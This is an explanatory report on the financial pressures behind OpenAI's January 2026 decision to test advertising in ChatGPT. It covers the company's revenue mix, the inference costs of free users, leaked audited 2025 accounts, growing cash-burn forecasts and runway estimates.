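# The financial pressures behind OpenAI's January 2026 move into ChatGPT advertising

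## How ChatGPT makes and spends money

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the Free tier and in Go, its cheapest subscription, which costs $8 a month in the US. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a last resort. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned at the time, and many commentators linked the move into advertising to its losses.

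### Who pays

At the start of 2026, OpenAI earned its money in three main ways. Consumers subscribed to ChatGPT, choosing between Go, Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. Employers bought subscriptions for their staff. Software developers paid, according to use, for the API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, listed these sources in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), two days after the advertising announcement, and presented advertising as the next step in the same progression.

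Consumers still brought in most of OpenAI's revenue when it decided on advertising in January 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic, birds of an enterprise feather* (Parekh, 2026) quotes Friar telling CNBC that month that the business was 60 percent consumer and 40 percent enterprise, compared with 70 and 30 percent a year earlier. Enterprise revenue moved ahead that summer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

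Few of those consumers paid. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, gives the best figures: more than 900 million weekly active users (people who use ChatGPT at least once a week) and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. Subscribers were therefore about 5.6 percent of weekly users. This ratio is approximate because both numbers are minimums, and it leaves out more than 9 million paying business users. Including them would raise it to about 6.5 percent if none were also consumer subscribers.

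Journalists more often write that 5 percent of users pay. That figure fits July 2025, when about 35 million people paid, according to a report by The Information cited in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025). The February figure is closer in time to the decision, but it may be slightly high for mid-January, since OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers.

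OpenAI did not expect to turn most of the others into subscribers. According to the same report, it forecast that 8.5 percent of 2.6 billion weekly users would pay in 2030. It also expected about a fifth of its revenue to come from new products such as shopping and advertising features. So the company was planning some version of advertising by November 2025 at the latest.

### What a free user costs

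AI companies buy computing capacity, or compute, for training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous calculations over text and other data for weeks or months, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, so its cost rises with every question.

A language model generates its reply a fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment requires another round of calculation on expensive chips. Long answers therefore cost more than short ones, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before replying, cost more still. Search engines and social networks also have running costs, but they don't have to generate something new for each visitor. A search engine does most of its work in advance by building an index, and a social network mostly distributes posts that its users have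 already written.

In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption* estimated ChatGPT's computing cost at about $694,000 a day, or 0.36 cents a query. By an investor's estimate in N47's *The economics of Intelligence on Tap*, Google's cost per search had fallen to between 0.03 and 0.1 cents by 2022, while its revenue per search was about 1.6 cents. On these rough estimates, a chatbot query cost about four to twelve times as much as a search. That was still less than Google earned per search, so advertising could in principle have covered the cost of a plain text answer, but OpenAI earned nothing from free queries.

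The 2023 estimate is too old to describe ChatGPT in 2026. Computing became cheaper and models more efficient, but total costs rose because people used the models more and for more demanding work. *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026), a newsletter from The Information, reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025 to $8.4 billion, above its forecast of $6.6 billion. Demand exceeded the computing capacity OpenAI had reserved, so it had to rent more servers at higher prices. Image and video generation added to the demand.

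Of that $8.4 billion, $4.5 billion went on paying users and $3.9 billion on free users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, also gives about $4 billion for free users, but it derives that figure from The Information's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. Spread over some 865 million nonpaying weekly users, $3.9 billion comes to about $4.50 each for the year, roughly what a Plus subscriber pays per week. The true figure is somewhat higher because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of 2025.

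These numbers became public on 24 February 2026, after the first advertisements had appeared. But they came from OpenAI's own financial forecasts, so its managers presumably had these or similar figures in January.

Free users lower OpenAI's margins, the share of revenue left after certain costs. The Information reported in December 2025 that the margin on paying users, after the cost of running the models (inference), had reached about 70 percent by that October. The gross margin for 2025, which also covers free users, was 33 percent. A rough calculation reproduces most of the difference. Of OpenAI's $13.1 billion in revenue for the year, about 66 percent is left after subtracting inference for paying users only, and about 36 percent after subtracting all inference.

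Free users benefit OpenAI because some subscribe later and their use makes the product familiar. Sevilla and colleagues treat free access as OpenAI's main form of marketing. They suspect that the company recorded the cost of free access as a marketing expense in the first half of 2025, because its reported marketing bill for those months, $2 billion, was hard to reconcile with earlier figures. The Information has noted that some AI startups do the same, which raises the gross margin without changing the total loss.

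OpenAI forecast that the cost of serving free users would barely grow. It expected to spend $4.8 billion on inference for them in 2026, about a third of its $14.1 billion in inference costs, and $5.1 billion in 2030, or 6 percent of roughly $85 billion. Over the same years it hoped to reach 2.75 billion weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If the share who pay also rises to 8.5 percent, the cost of each free user has to fall to about $2 a year.

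OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that keeping the Free and Go tiers fast and reliable "requires significant infrastructure and ongoing investment", which ads help to fund. Free users can turn the ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

### Why growth does not settle the matter

Growth can help a company cover a large fixed expense such as training only if each customer brings in more than they cost to serve. Otherwise, growth adds to its losses. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* uses this distinction against Ed Zitron, a journalist who had long argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. Its evidence came from Zitron's own scoop, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which drew on leaked audited accounts. In those accounts, the cost of revenue, meaning the direct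 cost of providing the service, was $7.5 billion in 2025, leaving a margin of 43 percent of revenue. That margin may be overstated if some of the inference cost for free users is counted as marketing. But the lower figure of 33 percent is still positive, so the objection to Zitron stands.

Until February 2026, each new free user added costs but no revenue unless they later subscribed or bought something through ChatGPT.

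Sevilla and colleagues tried to work out whether the surplus from running models covers the cost of developing them, using the period from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. They admit that the choice of four months is arbitrary, because work on older models also fed into GPT-5 and work on GPT-5 will feed into its successors. But they estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in all of 2025, nearly four times what the free users cost. Even if advertising had covered the full cost of free users, most of OpenAI's deficit would have remained.

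### One year, several losses

Reports on OpenAI's finances use several measures, often without labels. The differences are easier to see in an invented company, Harbor, which sells chatbot subscriptions. Its monthly revenue rises steadily from $5 million in January to $15 million in December, totaling $120 million. Running the business costs $200 million, including $30 million of pay in shares. Harbor also pays $10 million in interest. Its investors can convert loans into shares, and because Harbor has become more valuable, accounting rules require it to record a $60 million charge, although no money changes hands. In December some customers pay $15 million in advance for the following year. Harbor ends the year with $90 million in the bank.

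| Measure | How to work it out | Harbor's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized run rate | Revenue of the latest month, times twelve | $180 million |
| Operating loss | Costs of running the business minus the year's revenue | $80 million |
| Net loss | Operating loss plus interest and accounting charges | $150 million |
| Cash burn | Cash paid out minus cash received, before new funding | $45 million |
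| Runway | Cash in hand divided by yearly cash burn | 2 years |

Cash burn is the smallest of the three losses because the shares and the accounting charge cost Harbor no cash, and because the advance payments arrived before they counted as revenue. Some companies also publish an "adjusted" operating loss that leaves out pay in shares, which for Harbor would be $50 million. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that Harbor lost $45 million, $50 million, $80 million or $150 million in the same year. Runway assumes that the burn stays the same. If Harbor's burn doubles next year, the money will last only one year.

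OpenAI's own figures also vary widely. The "$20B+" that Friar gave for 2025 is a run rate, well above the company's actual revenue of $13.1 billion for the year. Published figures for its 2025 loss range from about $8 billion of cash burn to a net loss of about $60.4 billion, of which $38.5 billion was attributable to OpenAI itself and the rest to holders of minority stakes. Cash burn and runway probably matter most for the decision on advertising, because a company fails when it can't pay its bills, and accounting charges don't have to be paid in cash. A net loss can still hurt the company indirectly if it scares off the investors whose money extends the runway.

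### The events of the winter

The main events fall within ten weeks.

- **1 December 2025:** Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that put improvements to ChatGPT first and delayed other work, advertising included, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).
- **16 January 2026:** OpenAI announced the advertising test and brought the Go tier to the US, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*.
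- **26 January 2026:** Altman said that OpenAI would slow its hiring.
- **9 February 2026:** The first advertisements went out to logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers in the US.

Financial pressure may have caused OpenAI's move into advertising, determined its timing, or only accompanied it. If it was the cause, OpenAI would have kept ChatGPT free of advertisements had its finances been comfortable. If it determined the timing, OpenAI would have introduced advertisements anyway, but later than January. If it only accompanied the move, a richer OpenAI would have done the same thing in the same month, because the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying are an obvious audience for advertising. On 1 December, OpenAI postponed its work on advertising even though its costs far exceeded its revenue, which complicates the simplest explanation, that the company was short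 of cash and turned to the nearest new source.

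## What the 2025 accounts show

OpenAI, a private company, had not published its accounts when it decided on advertising. The fullest record of its 2025 finances is the set of leaked audited accounts that Zitron reported on 15 June 2026. He shared them with the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. Its article, *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, also includes an unnamed person's explanation of the losses. OpenAI declined to comment.

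Leaked figures call for some caution, and Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, preferred to wait for the final versions that a stock market listing would bring. But Zitron, who published the documents, is unlikely to have slanted them to suit his case, because they contradict his own earlier claims. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, points out that in April 2026 he called revenue of $13 billion for 2025 "very unlikely". He had also put revenue for the first half of that year at only $2.27 billion. The audited revenue for the full year was $13.07 billion.

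### Revenue and costs

| | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 2.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |

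OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, down from $3.37 in 2024. Its operating loss still more than doubled because the company had grown so much.

OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion, which was $6.1 billion more than its entire revenue. The company would therefore have made an operating loss even if marketing, administration and serving its customers had cost nothing. Epoch AI had estimated the research and development cost at only $15 billion.

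Sales and marketing grew fastest. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that this line includes part of the cost of free users, and the accounts give this some support when compared with OpenAI's internal figures. In the accounts, gross margin rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, by Obsolete's calculation. OpenAI's internal "adjusted" margin fell from 40 to 33 percent, against a target of 46 percent, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. The adjusted margin implies direct costs of about $2.2 billion in 2024, less than the accounts show, and about $8.8 billion in 2025, $1.3 billion more than the accounts show. Some direct costs may therefore have moved to another line in 2025.

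It is uncertain how much inference spending OpenAI recorded outside the cost of revenue. Inference cost $8.4 billion in total and the cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, so if the two figures are comparable, at least $0.9 billion of inference must appear elsewhere in the accounts. A much larger sum is less plausible, because Microsoft supplied most of the computing behind the cost of revenue, and OpenAI recorded only about half a billion dollars of Microsoft's charges under sales and marketing.

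### Whether revenue met the target

Reports differ on whether OpenAI beat or missed its 2025 revenue target, mostly because they refer to different targets. Total revenue for the year was $100 million above OpenAI's own forecast of about $13 billion, according to The Decoder.

The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* gives a much easier target of $10 billion without citing a source, and Tolomia (2026) repeats the number in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. It may be the target for ChatGPT alone. An earlier forecast, in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, split the expected $13 billion for 2025 into about $10 billion from ChatGPT, $2 billion from the API and $1 billion from agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

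The reports that OpenAI missed its targets originated in an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI fell short of several monthly sales targets in 2026 and of a goal of one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025. Neither is a target for 2025 revenue. *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as CFO Raises Concerns*, published by Chatly, a company that sells an AI app, adds a missed annual revenue target for ChatGPT, but AAP's news agency summary, *OpenAI falls short of revenue, user targets* (2026), does not include it. Altman and Friar called the Journal's report "ridiculous", but the rest of their statement was about buying compute, not the targets.

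OpenAI could have beaten its total revenue target even if ChatGPT missed its own. Weak ChatGPT subscription sales would be a more direct reason to sell advertisements in ChatGPT than the company's total revenue, but there is little evidence that sales were weak.

### What Microsoft received

Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing, charged the company $17.2 billion in 2025. That was about half of OpenAI's costs and more than its revenue.

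| Purpose | Microsoft's charges ($ billion) | Share of OpenAI's costs for that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 | 55 percent |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 81 percent |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 | 9 percent |
| General and administrative | 0.04 | 3 percent |

Zitron believes the research and development charge is mostly the cost of training models, which seems likely given what Microsoft sells. His published figures do not divide the other $8.6 billion of research and development spending between staff and other suppliers.

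The $17.2 billion is an expense, and OpenAI did not pay all of it in cash during the year, though Zitron and Tolomia both write that it "paid" Microsoft these sums. At the end of December, OpenAI still owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion. It also covered some of its bills with computing credits from Microsoft, which the Financial Times' unnamed source counts among the non-cash costs.

A rough check suggests that credits and unpaid bills mattered a good deal. OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion and cash burn of about $8 billion imply that it spent about $21 billion in cash. If $17.2 billion of that had gone to Microsoft, only about $4 billion would have been left for salaries, marketing and all other suppliers, but sales and marketing costs outside Microsoft alone were more than $5 billion.

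Much smaller sums went the other way. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, paid it $867 million.

### From the operating loss to the net loss

The net loss is almost three times the operating loss. This table shows the steps from the operating loss to the net loss, and then to the $38.53 billion in Zitron's opening sentence.

| Step | Change ($ billion) | Loss after this step ($ billion) |
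|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | | 20.92 |
| Higher value of investors' convertible interests and warrants | +41.55 | 62.47 |
| Interest and other items, on balance a gain | −2.12 | 60.35 (net loss) |
| Loss assigned to "noncontrolling members" | −17.87 | 42.48 |
| Loss assigned to "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | −3.95 | 38.53 (net loss attributable to OpenAI) |

Zitron did not itemize the gain of $2.12 billion, which is simply what remains between the other figures.

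The $41.55 billion charge comes from how OpenAI used to raise money. Until it became a public benefit corporation in late 2025, it gave investors rights that could later convert into a stake, instead of ordinary shares. Under US accounting rules, a company must treat such rights as debt and revalue that debt as its own value rises. If an investor pays $1 billion for a right that is later worth $3 billion, the company must record a $2 billion loss, which, like Harbor's charge, costs it no cash. Warrants, which let their holder buy shares at a fixed price, can produce the same kind of charge.

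Zitron attributes the charge to OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. The Financial Times explains more precisely that the old structure produced the charge through repeated revaluations, and that the conversion should stop it from recurring. This part of OpenAI's loss grew as investors valued the company more highly.

The Financial Times' source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, over $11 billion less than the $41.55 billion in the accounts. The lower figure may cover only the investors' convertible rights and not the warrants, or it may be OpenAI's own share of the charge, excluding the part attributed to other owners. The source used the figure to explain why the loss attributable to OpenAI rose from $5 billion to about $39 billion, which fits the second reading because the full charge is larger than that $34 billion increase. Neither Zitron nor the Financial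 Times reconciles the two figures.

The last two steps in the table divide the loss among owners on paper. They do not reduce costs, although Zitron describes them as "removing" costs, and they do not change how much cash the business needs. A parent company that controls a partly owned business reports all of that business's revenue and costs as its own, then assigns part of the profit or loss to the other owners. OpenAI did the same in 2024, when it attributed $5.09 billion of an $8.84 billion net loss to the company.

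Zitron wrote in his headline that losses rose nearly eightfold, from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Most of the increase came from the revaluation. The operating loss, which excludes it, rose 2.4-fold.

### The $8 billion figure

The Financial Times' source also said that OpenAI lost $8 billion excluding the charge and other non-cash expenses, such as pay in shares and the Microsoft credits. Subtracting the $30 billion charge from the $38.5 billion loss doesn't explain this figure, because it leaves only about half a billion dollars for all the other non-cash expenses. OpenAI's pay in shares was $2.5 billion in the first half of the year alone, according to *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, an earlier issue of Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

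The operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better starting point. Reducing it to $8 billion requires subtracting about $13 billion of non-cash costs, or about $11 billion if the $8 billion also includes the gain from interest and other items. Nobody has published a breakdown of those costs, so outsiders can't check the figure line by line.

That figure agrees with a report in The Decoder, again citing The Information, that OpenAI burned $8 billion in cash in 2025, slightly less than the $9 billion it had forecast that autumn. The agreement is reassuring, but both numbers probably come from OpenAI's own records, so neither independently confirms the other.

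OpenAI's cash burn rose from about $2 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025. The Next Web mistakenly calls the $8 billion an operating loss. Pixel Envy compares it with the 2024 loss of $5 billion, finds an increase of roughly 60 percent, and concludes that the operating loss is shrinking, though it shrank only relative to revenue. The two figures aren't comparable, because the $5 billion includes non-cash expenses and leaves out the part of the loss that fell on other owners.

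### How much cash was left

The $8 billion of cash burn, compared with the cash in hand, is the best measure of the pressure on OpenAI in January 2026. The operating loss overstates the cash OpenAI needed in 2025 because it includes share-based pay and computing credits. Somebody still bears those expenses, so the operating loss is a better guide to whether the business can cover its costs in the long run.

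The Information reported that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion. If it burned $8 billion over the full year, it burned about $5.5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much as in the first, even though its revenue also doubled to about $8.8 billion.

Sources disagree about how much cash OpenAI had left at the end of 2025. Zitron writes that it had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash, which would be about $25 billion. The Decoder gives roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents, a category that includes very safe investments a company can turn into cash within weeks. This broader category might explain some of the difference, but neither report gives enough detail to tell. The lower figure has the advantage of coming from audited statements.

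OpenAI also had some room to borrow. In November 2025 it had little debt of its own and had not drawn on a $4 billion credit facility from several US banks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025).

Even on the lower figure, OpenAI began 2026 with about three times as much cash as it had burned in 2025, so it was not about to run out of money when it announced the advertising test. But it expected to burn far more in the years ahead, and it may have been preparing for a later shortage.

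### What outsiders knew in January 2026

OpenAI's managers presumably knew their cash position when they decided on advertising, but everyone else had to rely on forecasts, partial leaks and estimates because the audited figures came out five months later.

The forecasts were fairly accurate on cash. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 against $13 billion in sales, for a "net loss" of $9 billion. That figure matches the company's forecast of its cash burn, so Fortune probably mislabeled it. The actual net loss was more than six times as large.

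Estimates of the accounting loss were much worse. On 28 January, the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Altman to ask for assurances that OpenAI would not seek a government bailout. She cited a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025 and an estimated $11.5 billion for the third quarter. Outsiders could estimate the third-quarter loss from Microsoft's accounts, which include its share of OpenAI's losses. Together, the figures suggested a loss of $25 billion in nine months. But in the first half of the year, the net loss was more than five times the cash that OpenAI burned.

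## How the forecasts of cash burn grew

OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and came to expect that it would burn far more later in the decade. Journalists obtained several forecasts that the company had prepared for investors and business partners. In early 2025, OpenAI still expected to take in slightly more cash than it spent from 2026 through 2030. By May 2026, it expected to burn about $305 billion over the same period.

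The table lists OpenAI's forecasts in the order it made them, in billions of dollars. A minus sign marks cash burn and a plus sign marks a surplus. Blank cells mean no figure is public.

| Forecast and first report | Known to exist on 16 January 2026? | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (The Information, April 2025) | Yes | −7 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 |
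| Summer 2025 (The Information, September 2025) | Yes | −9 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 |
| February 2026 (The Information) | No | −8 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 |
| May 2026 | No | | | | | | | −305 |
| July 2026 (Financial Times, September 2026) | No | | | | | | | −278 |
| Late 2026 (The Information, December 2026) | No | | −45 | −40 | | | | |

The yearly figures for the first three forecasts come from The Decoder, which took them from The Information's reporting. The figures are rounded, so the totals calculated from them may be off by a few billion dollars.

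### The first increase

In early 2025, OpenAI planned to burn about $46 billion over four years and to generate cash from 2029 onward, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025). PYMNTS puts the 2029 surplus at about $2 billion, while The Decoder puts it at about $12 billion. The larger figure fits better with OpenAI's next forecast, which was a total burn of $115 billion for 2025 through 2029. The Information described that total as about $80 billion higher than the previous one, which implies a previous total of about $35 billion, close to the $46 billion burn minus a $12 billion surplus.

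The Information reported that new total in early September 2025. ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier, but the company expected computing and data center costs to grow even faster. It planned to limit costs by developing its own server chips and facilities, according to Malay Mail (2025). The $115 billion is cash burn, and total spending would be far larger, though PYMNTS and Wong (2025), in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, both called the figure "spending".

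Two months later, The Wall Street Journal obtained financial documents that put OpenAI's 2028 operating loss at about $74 billion, roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI had shared these documents with investors during the summer, so they probably belong to the same forecast as the $115 billion rather than to a further revision. That forecast put 2028 cash burn at $47 billion, $27 billion less than the operating loss. The gap presumably reflects non-cash costs, as it did in the 2025 accounts.

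OpenAI made the summer forecast before it signed its most recent computing deals, and Smith expected the company to spend more than the documents indicated. Readers of the November coverage could therefore guess that the next forecast would be worse.

### The revision of February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI added about $111 billion to its expected cash burn through 2030. It also raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27 percent, The Information reported. Higher revenue on its own would have reduced the burn, so OpenAI's planned spending must have risen by considerably more than $111 billion.

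The net total for 2026 to 2030 understates how much money OpenAI had to find, because it includes a surplus expected in 2030, too late to pay earlier bills. The forecast burn for 2026 to 2029 doubled from $107 billion to $218 billion.

The forecasts of cash burn grew partly because OpenAI's gross margin was 33 percent in 2025, 13 percentage points below its target. On that year's revenue, that gap equals $1.7 billion, almost exactly the amount by which inference costs, which had quadrupled, exceeded their forecast. The extra servers that OpenAI rented at short notice therefore account for nearly all of the margin shortfall.

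OpenAI also became less optimistic about later years. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had hoped for a margin of 70 percent by 2029, about the level that successful software companies exceed, but now expected between 52 and 67 percent. The low end probably refers to 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend $14.1 billion on inference and forecast $30 billion in revenue, which would leave a margin of 53 percent.

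A lower margin explains only a small part of the $111 billion. On the $30 billion of revenue forecast for 2026, each percentage point of margin was worth $300 million. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year and around $65 billion in 2027, when it expected revenue of about $62 billion. Through 2030, training came to nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on training and running its models. No published report compares these figures with the previous forecast, so the exact split of the increase is unknown, but training is more likely than the lower margin to account for most of it.

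This weakens the case that OpenAI turned to advertising because free users made its forecasts worse. Free users add nothing to the cost of training, and OpenAI expected the cost of serving them to barely grow. Advertising could still help pay for training, like any other source of revenue. But the revenue forecast already included new business lines such as advertising, so OpenAI expected to burn more cash even after counting advertising revenue.

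The expected surplus for 2030 barely changed across the three detailed forecasts, at $41 billion, $38 billion and $39 billion. Over the same forecasts, 2029 went from an expected surplus of $12 billion to an expected burn of $51 billion. OpenAI wrote these forecasts for people it wanted money from, so it had an obvious interest in showing a large surplus at the end. The burn figures for the next year or two deserve more trust, although those were too low as well.

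No report gives the date of a first draft of the February revision, so it is unclear how much of it OpenAI's managers had seen when they announced the ad pilot. They knew in January that inference had cost more than planned. The company was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion when the new forecast came out, so its finance staff had probably been working on the numbers for some weeks.

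### How long the cash would have lasted

How long OpenAI's cash would last depends on the forecast of cash burn and on how much cash the company had at the end of 2025. The audited accounts imply $25 billion, while The Decoder's estimate is $40 billion. Because OpenAI expected to burn about twice as much in 2027 as in 2026, the last column of the table uses the higher rate from January 2027. None of the figures includes new funding.

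| Cash at the start of 2026 | Forecast | Runway if burn stays at the 2026 rate | Runway if burn rises in 2027 as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Summer 2025 ($17 billion, then $35 billion) | 18 months | 15 months |
| $25 billion | February 2026 ($25 billion, then $57 billion) | 12 months | 12 months |
| $40 billion | Summer 2025 | 28 months | 20 months |
| $40 billion | February 2026 | 19 months | 15 months |

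The unused $4 billion credit line would have covered about two or three more months of cash burn at the 2026 rates. Under any of these assumptions, OpenAI could pay its bills through all or nearly all of 2026, and under most of them it needed new money during 2027. It would have to raise that money well before it ran out, because investors offer worse terms to a company they know is desperate. If funding failed to arrive, OpenAI could delay that date somewhat by slowing its spending.

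Each extra month of runway required about $1.4 billion at the lower burn rate and $2.1 billion at the higher one. An ad test in one country was unlikely to raise that much in its first months, whereas one large funding round could cover a year or more. If the short runway influenced the decision to introduce ads, it more likely did so through investors, who might pay more for a company with a new source of revenue.

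### Predictions that the money would run out

Outside analysts expected heavy cash burn even before the February revision. Deutsche Bank expected OpenAI to accumulate about $143 billion of negative free cash flow between 2024 and 2029, and its analysts wrote that "we are firmly in uncharted territory". *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization*, by the market research firm EMARKETER, compares this with the early losses of other companies. Uber lost about $18 billion over six years, Tesla $9 billion over nine and Amazon about $1 billion over almost five. The comparison is rough because it mixes cash flow with profit, but OpenAI's figure is about eight times Uber's. HSBC had also projected a large funding gap for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

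Deutsche Bank's estimate was about $25 billion higher than OpenAI's own forecast at the time, which was about $118 billion for the same six years. In February, OpenAI raised its forecast for those years to about $228 billion, well above the bank's estimate.

On 13 January 2026, three days before the advertising announcement, The New York Times published *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money* by Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Mallaby accepted that AI was a real advance but doubted that capital markets could finance it until it became profitable. Google, Microsoft and Meta could pay for AI out of their existing businesses, but OpenAI could not, so he thought Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company would probably absorb it. Futurism quotes his estimate that OpenAI's money could run out "over the next 18 months",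 or by mid-July 2027.

Under the summer forecast, $25 billion of cash would last 15 to 18 months, which is close to Mallaby's date. His date is therefore when OpenAI would run out of money if it raised nothing, and his argument depends on whether investors would refuse to fund it. He gave the same 18 months in a later interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, which moved the deadline back.

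OpenAI had defended its spending against similar doubts in November 2025. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that demand for AI exceeded the available compute. Altman wrote on X that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for the company than having too much, but neither he nor the spokesman explained where the cash would come from.

According to Smith, Friar said that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. If she meant profit, that is hard to reconcile with the 2025 accounts. Serving customers, marketing and administration cost $14.8 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion, so OpenAI would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion even if it had spent nothing on research and development. She may have meant cash. OpenAI could perhaps have ended its $8 billion cash burn by cutting that much from research, but it would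 then probably have fallen behind its rivals, and its investors had put in money expecting growth.

The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* considered other ways to cut the losses. OpenAI could raise prices or restrict access, but either step might slow its growth while competitors were close behind. The Economist inferred that the losses helped to explain why OpenAI was looking for new ways to make money from its technology, though OpenAI did not say so. One attraction of advertising was that the company could earn money from free users without charging them or shutting them out.

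### How 2026 turned out

OpenAI now expects $35 billion in revenue for 2026, up from the $30 billion it forecast in February. It took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue then jumped to $10 billion in the third quarter, helped by new models, price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. The new forecast looks attainable. It requires $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, and the annualized run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September would produce $12.5 billion without further growth.

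The adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Including stock-based pay, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 in 2025.

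At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would lose $54 billion in a year. In the summer of 2025, it had expected its operating loss to peak at $74 billion in 2028, on revenue of nearly $100 billion. The 2026 rate was almost three-quarters of that peak, on well under half the revenue.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest forecasts of cash burn, which are $45 billion for 2026, about 80 percent above the February forecast, and another $40 billion for 2027. Ehsan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* that OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. The company burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, a pace of less than $15 billion a year, so the overrun came later in the year. Ehsan attributes it to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno,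 a planned consumer device and tougher competition.

These figures imply that OpenAI will burn about $41 billion in the last nine months of 2026, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. That is well above its adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters. In 2025, its cash burn was less than half its operating loss. The operating loss therefore no longer seems to overstate the cash OpenAI needs. One possible reason for the change is that OpenAI now buys more equipment, which it pays for at once while its accounts spread the cost over several years.

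The December forecast puts total cash burn for 2026 and 2027 at $85 billion, only slightly more than the $82 billion forecast in February. But the improvement in 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. In February, OpenAI had expected about $62 billion for that year. If revenue only reached the February figure and spending did not fall, the company would burn about $83 billion in 2027 alone. The actual burn would be somewhat lower, because lower sales would also reduce inference costs.

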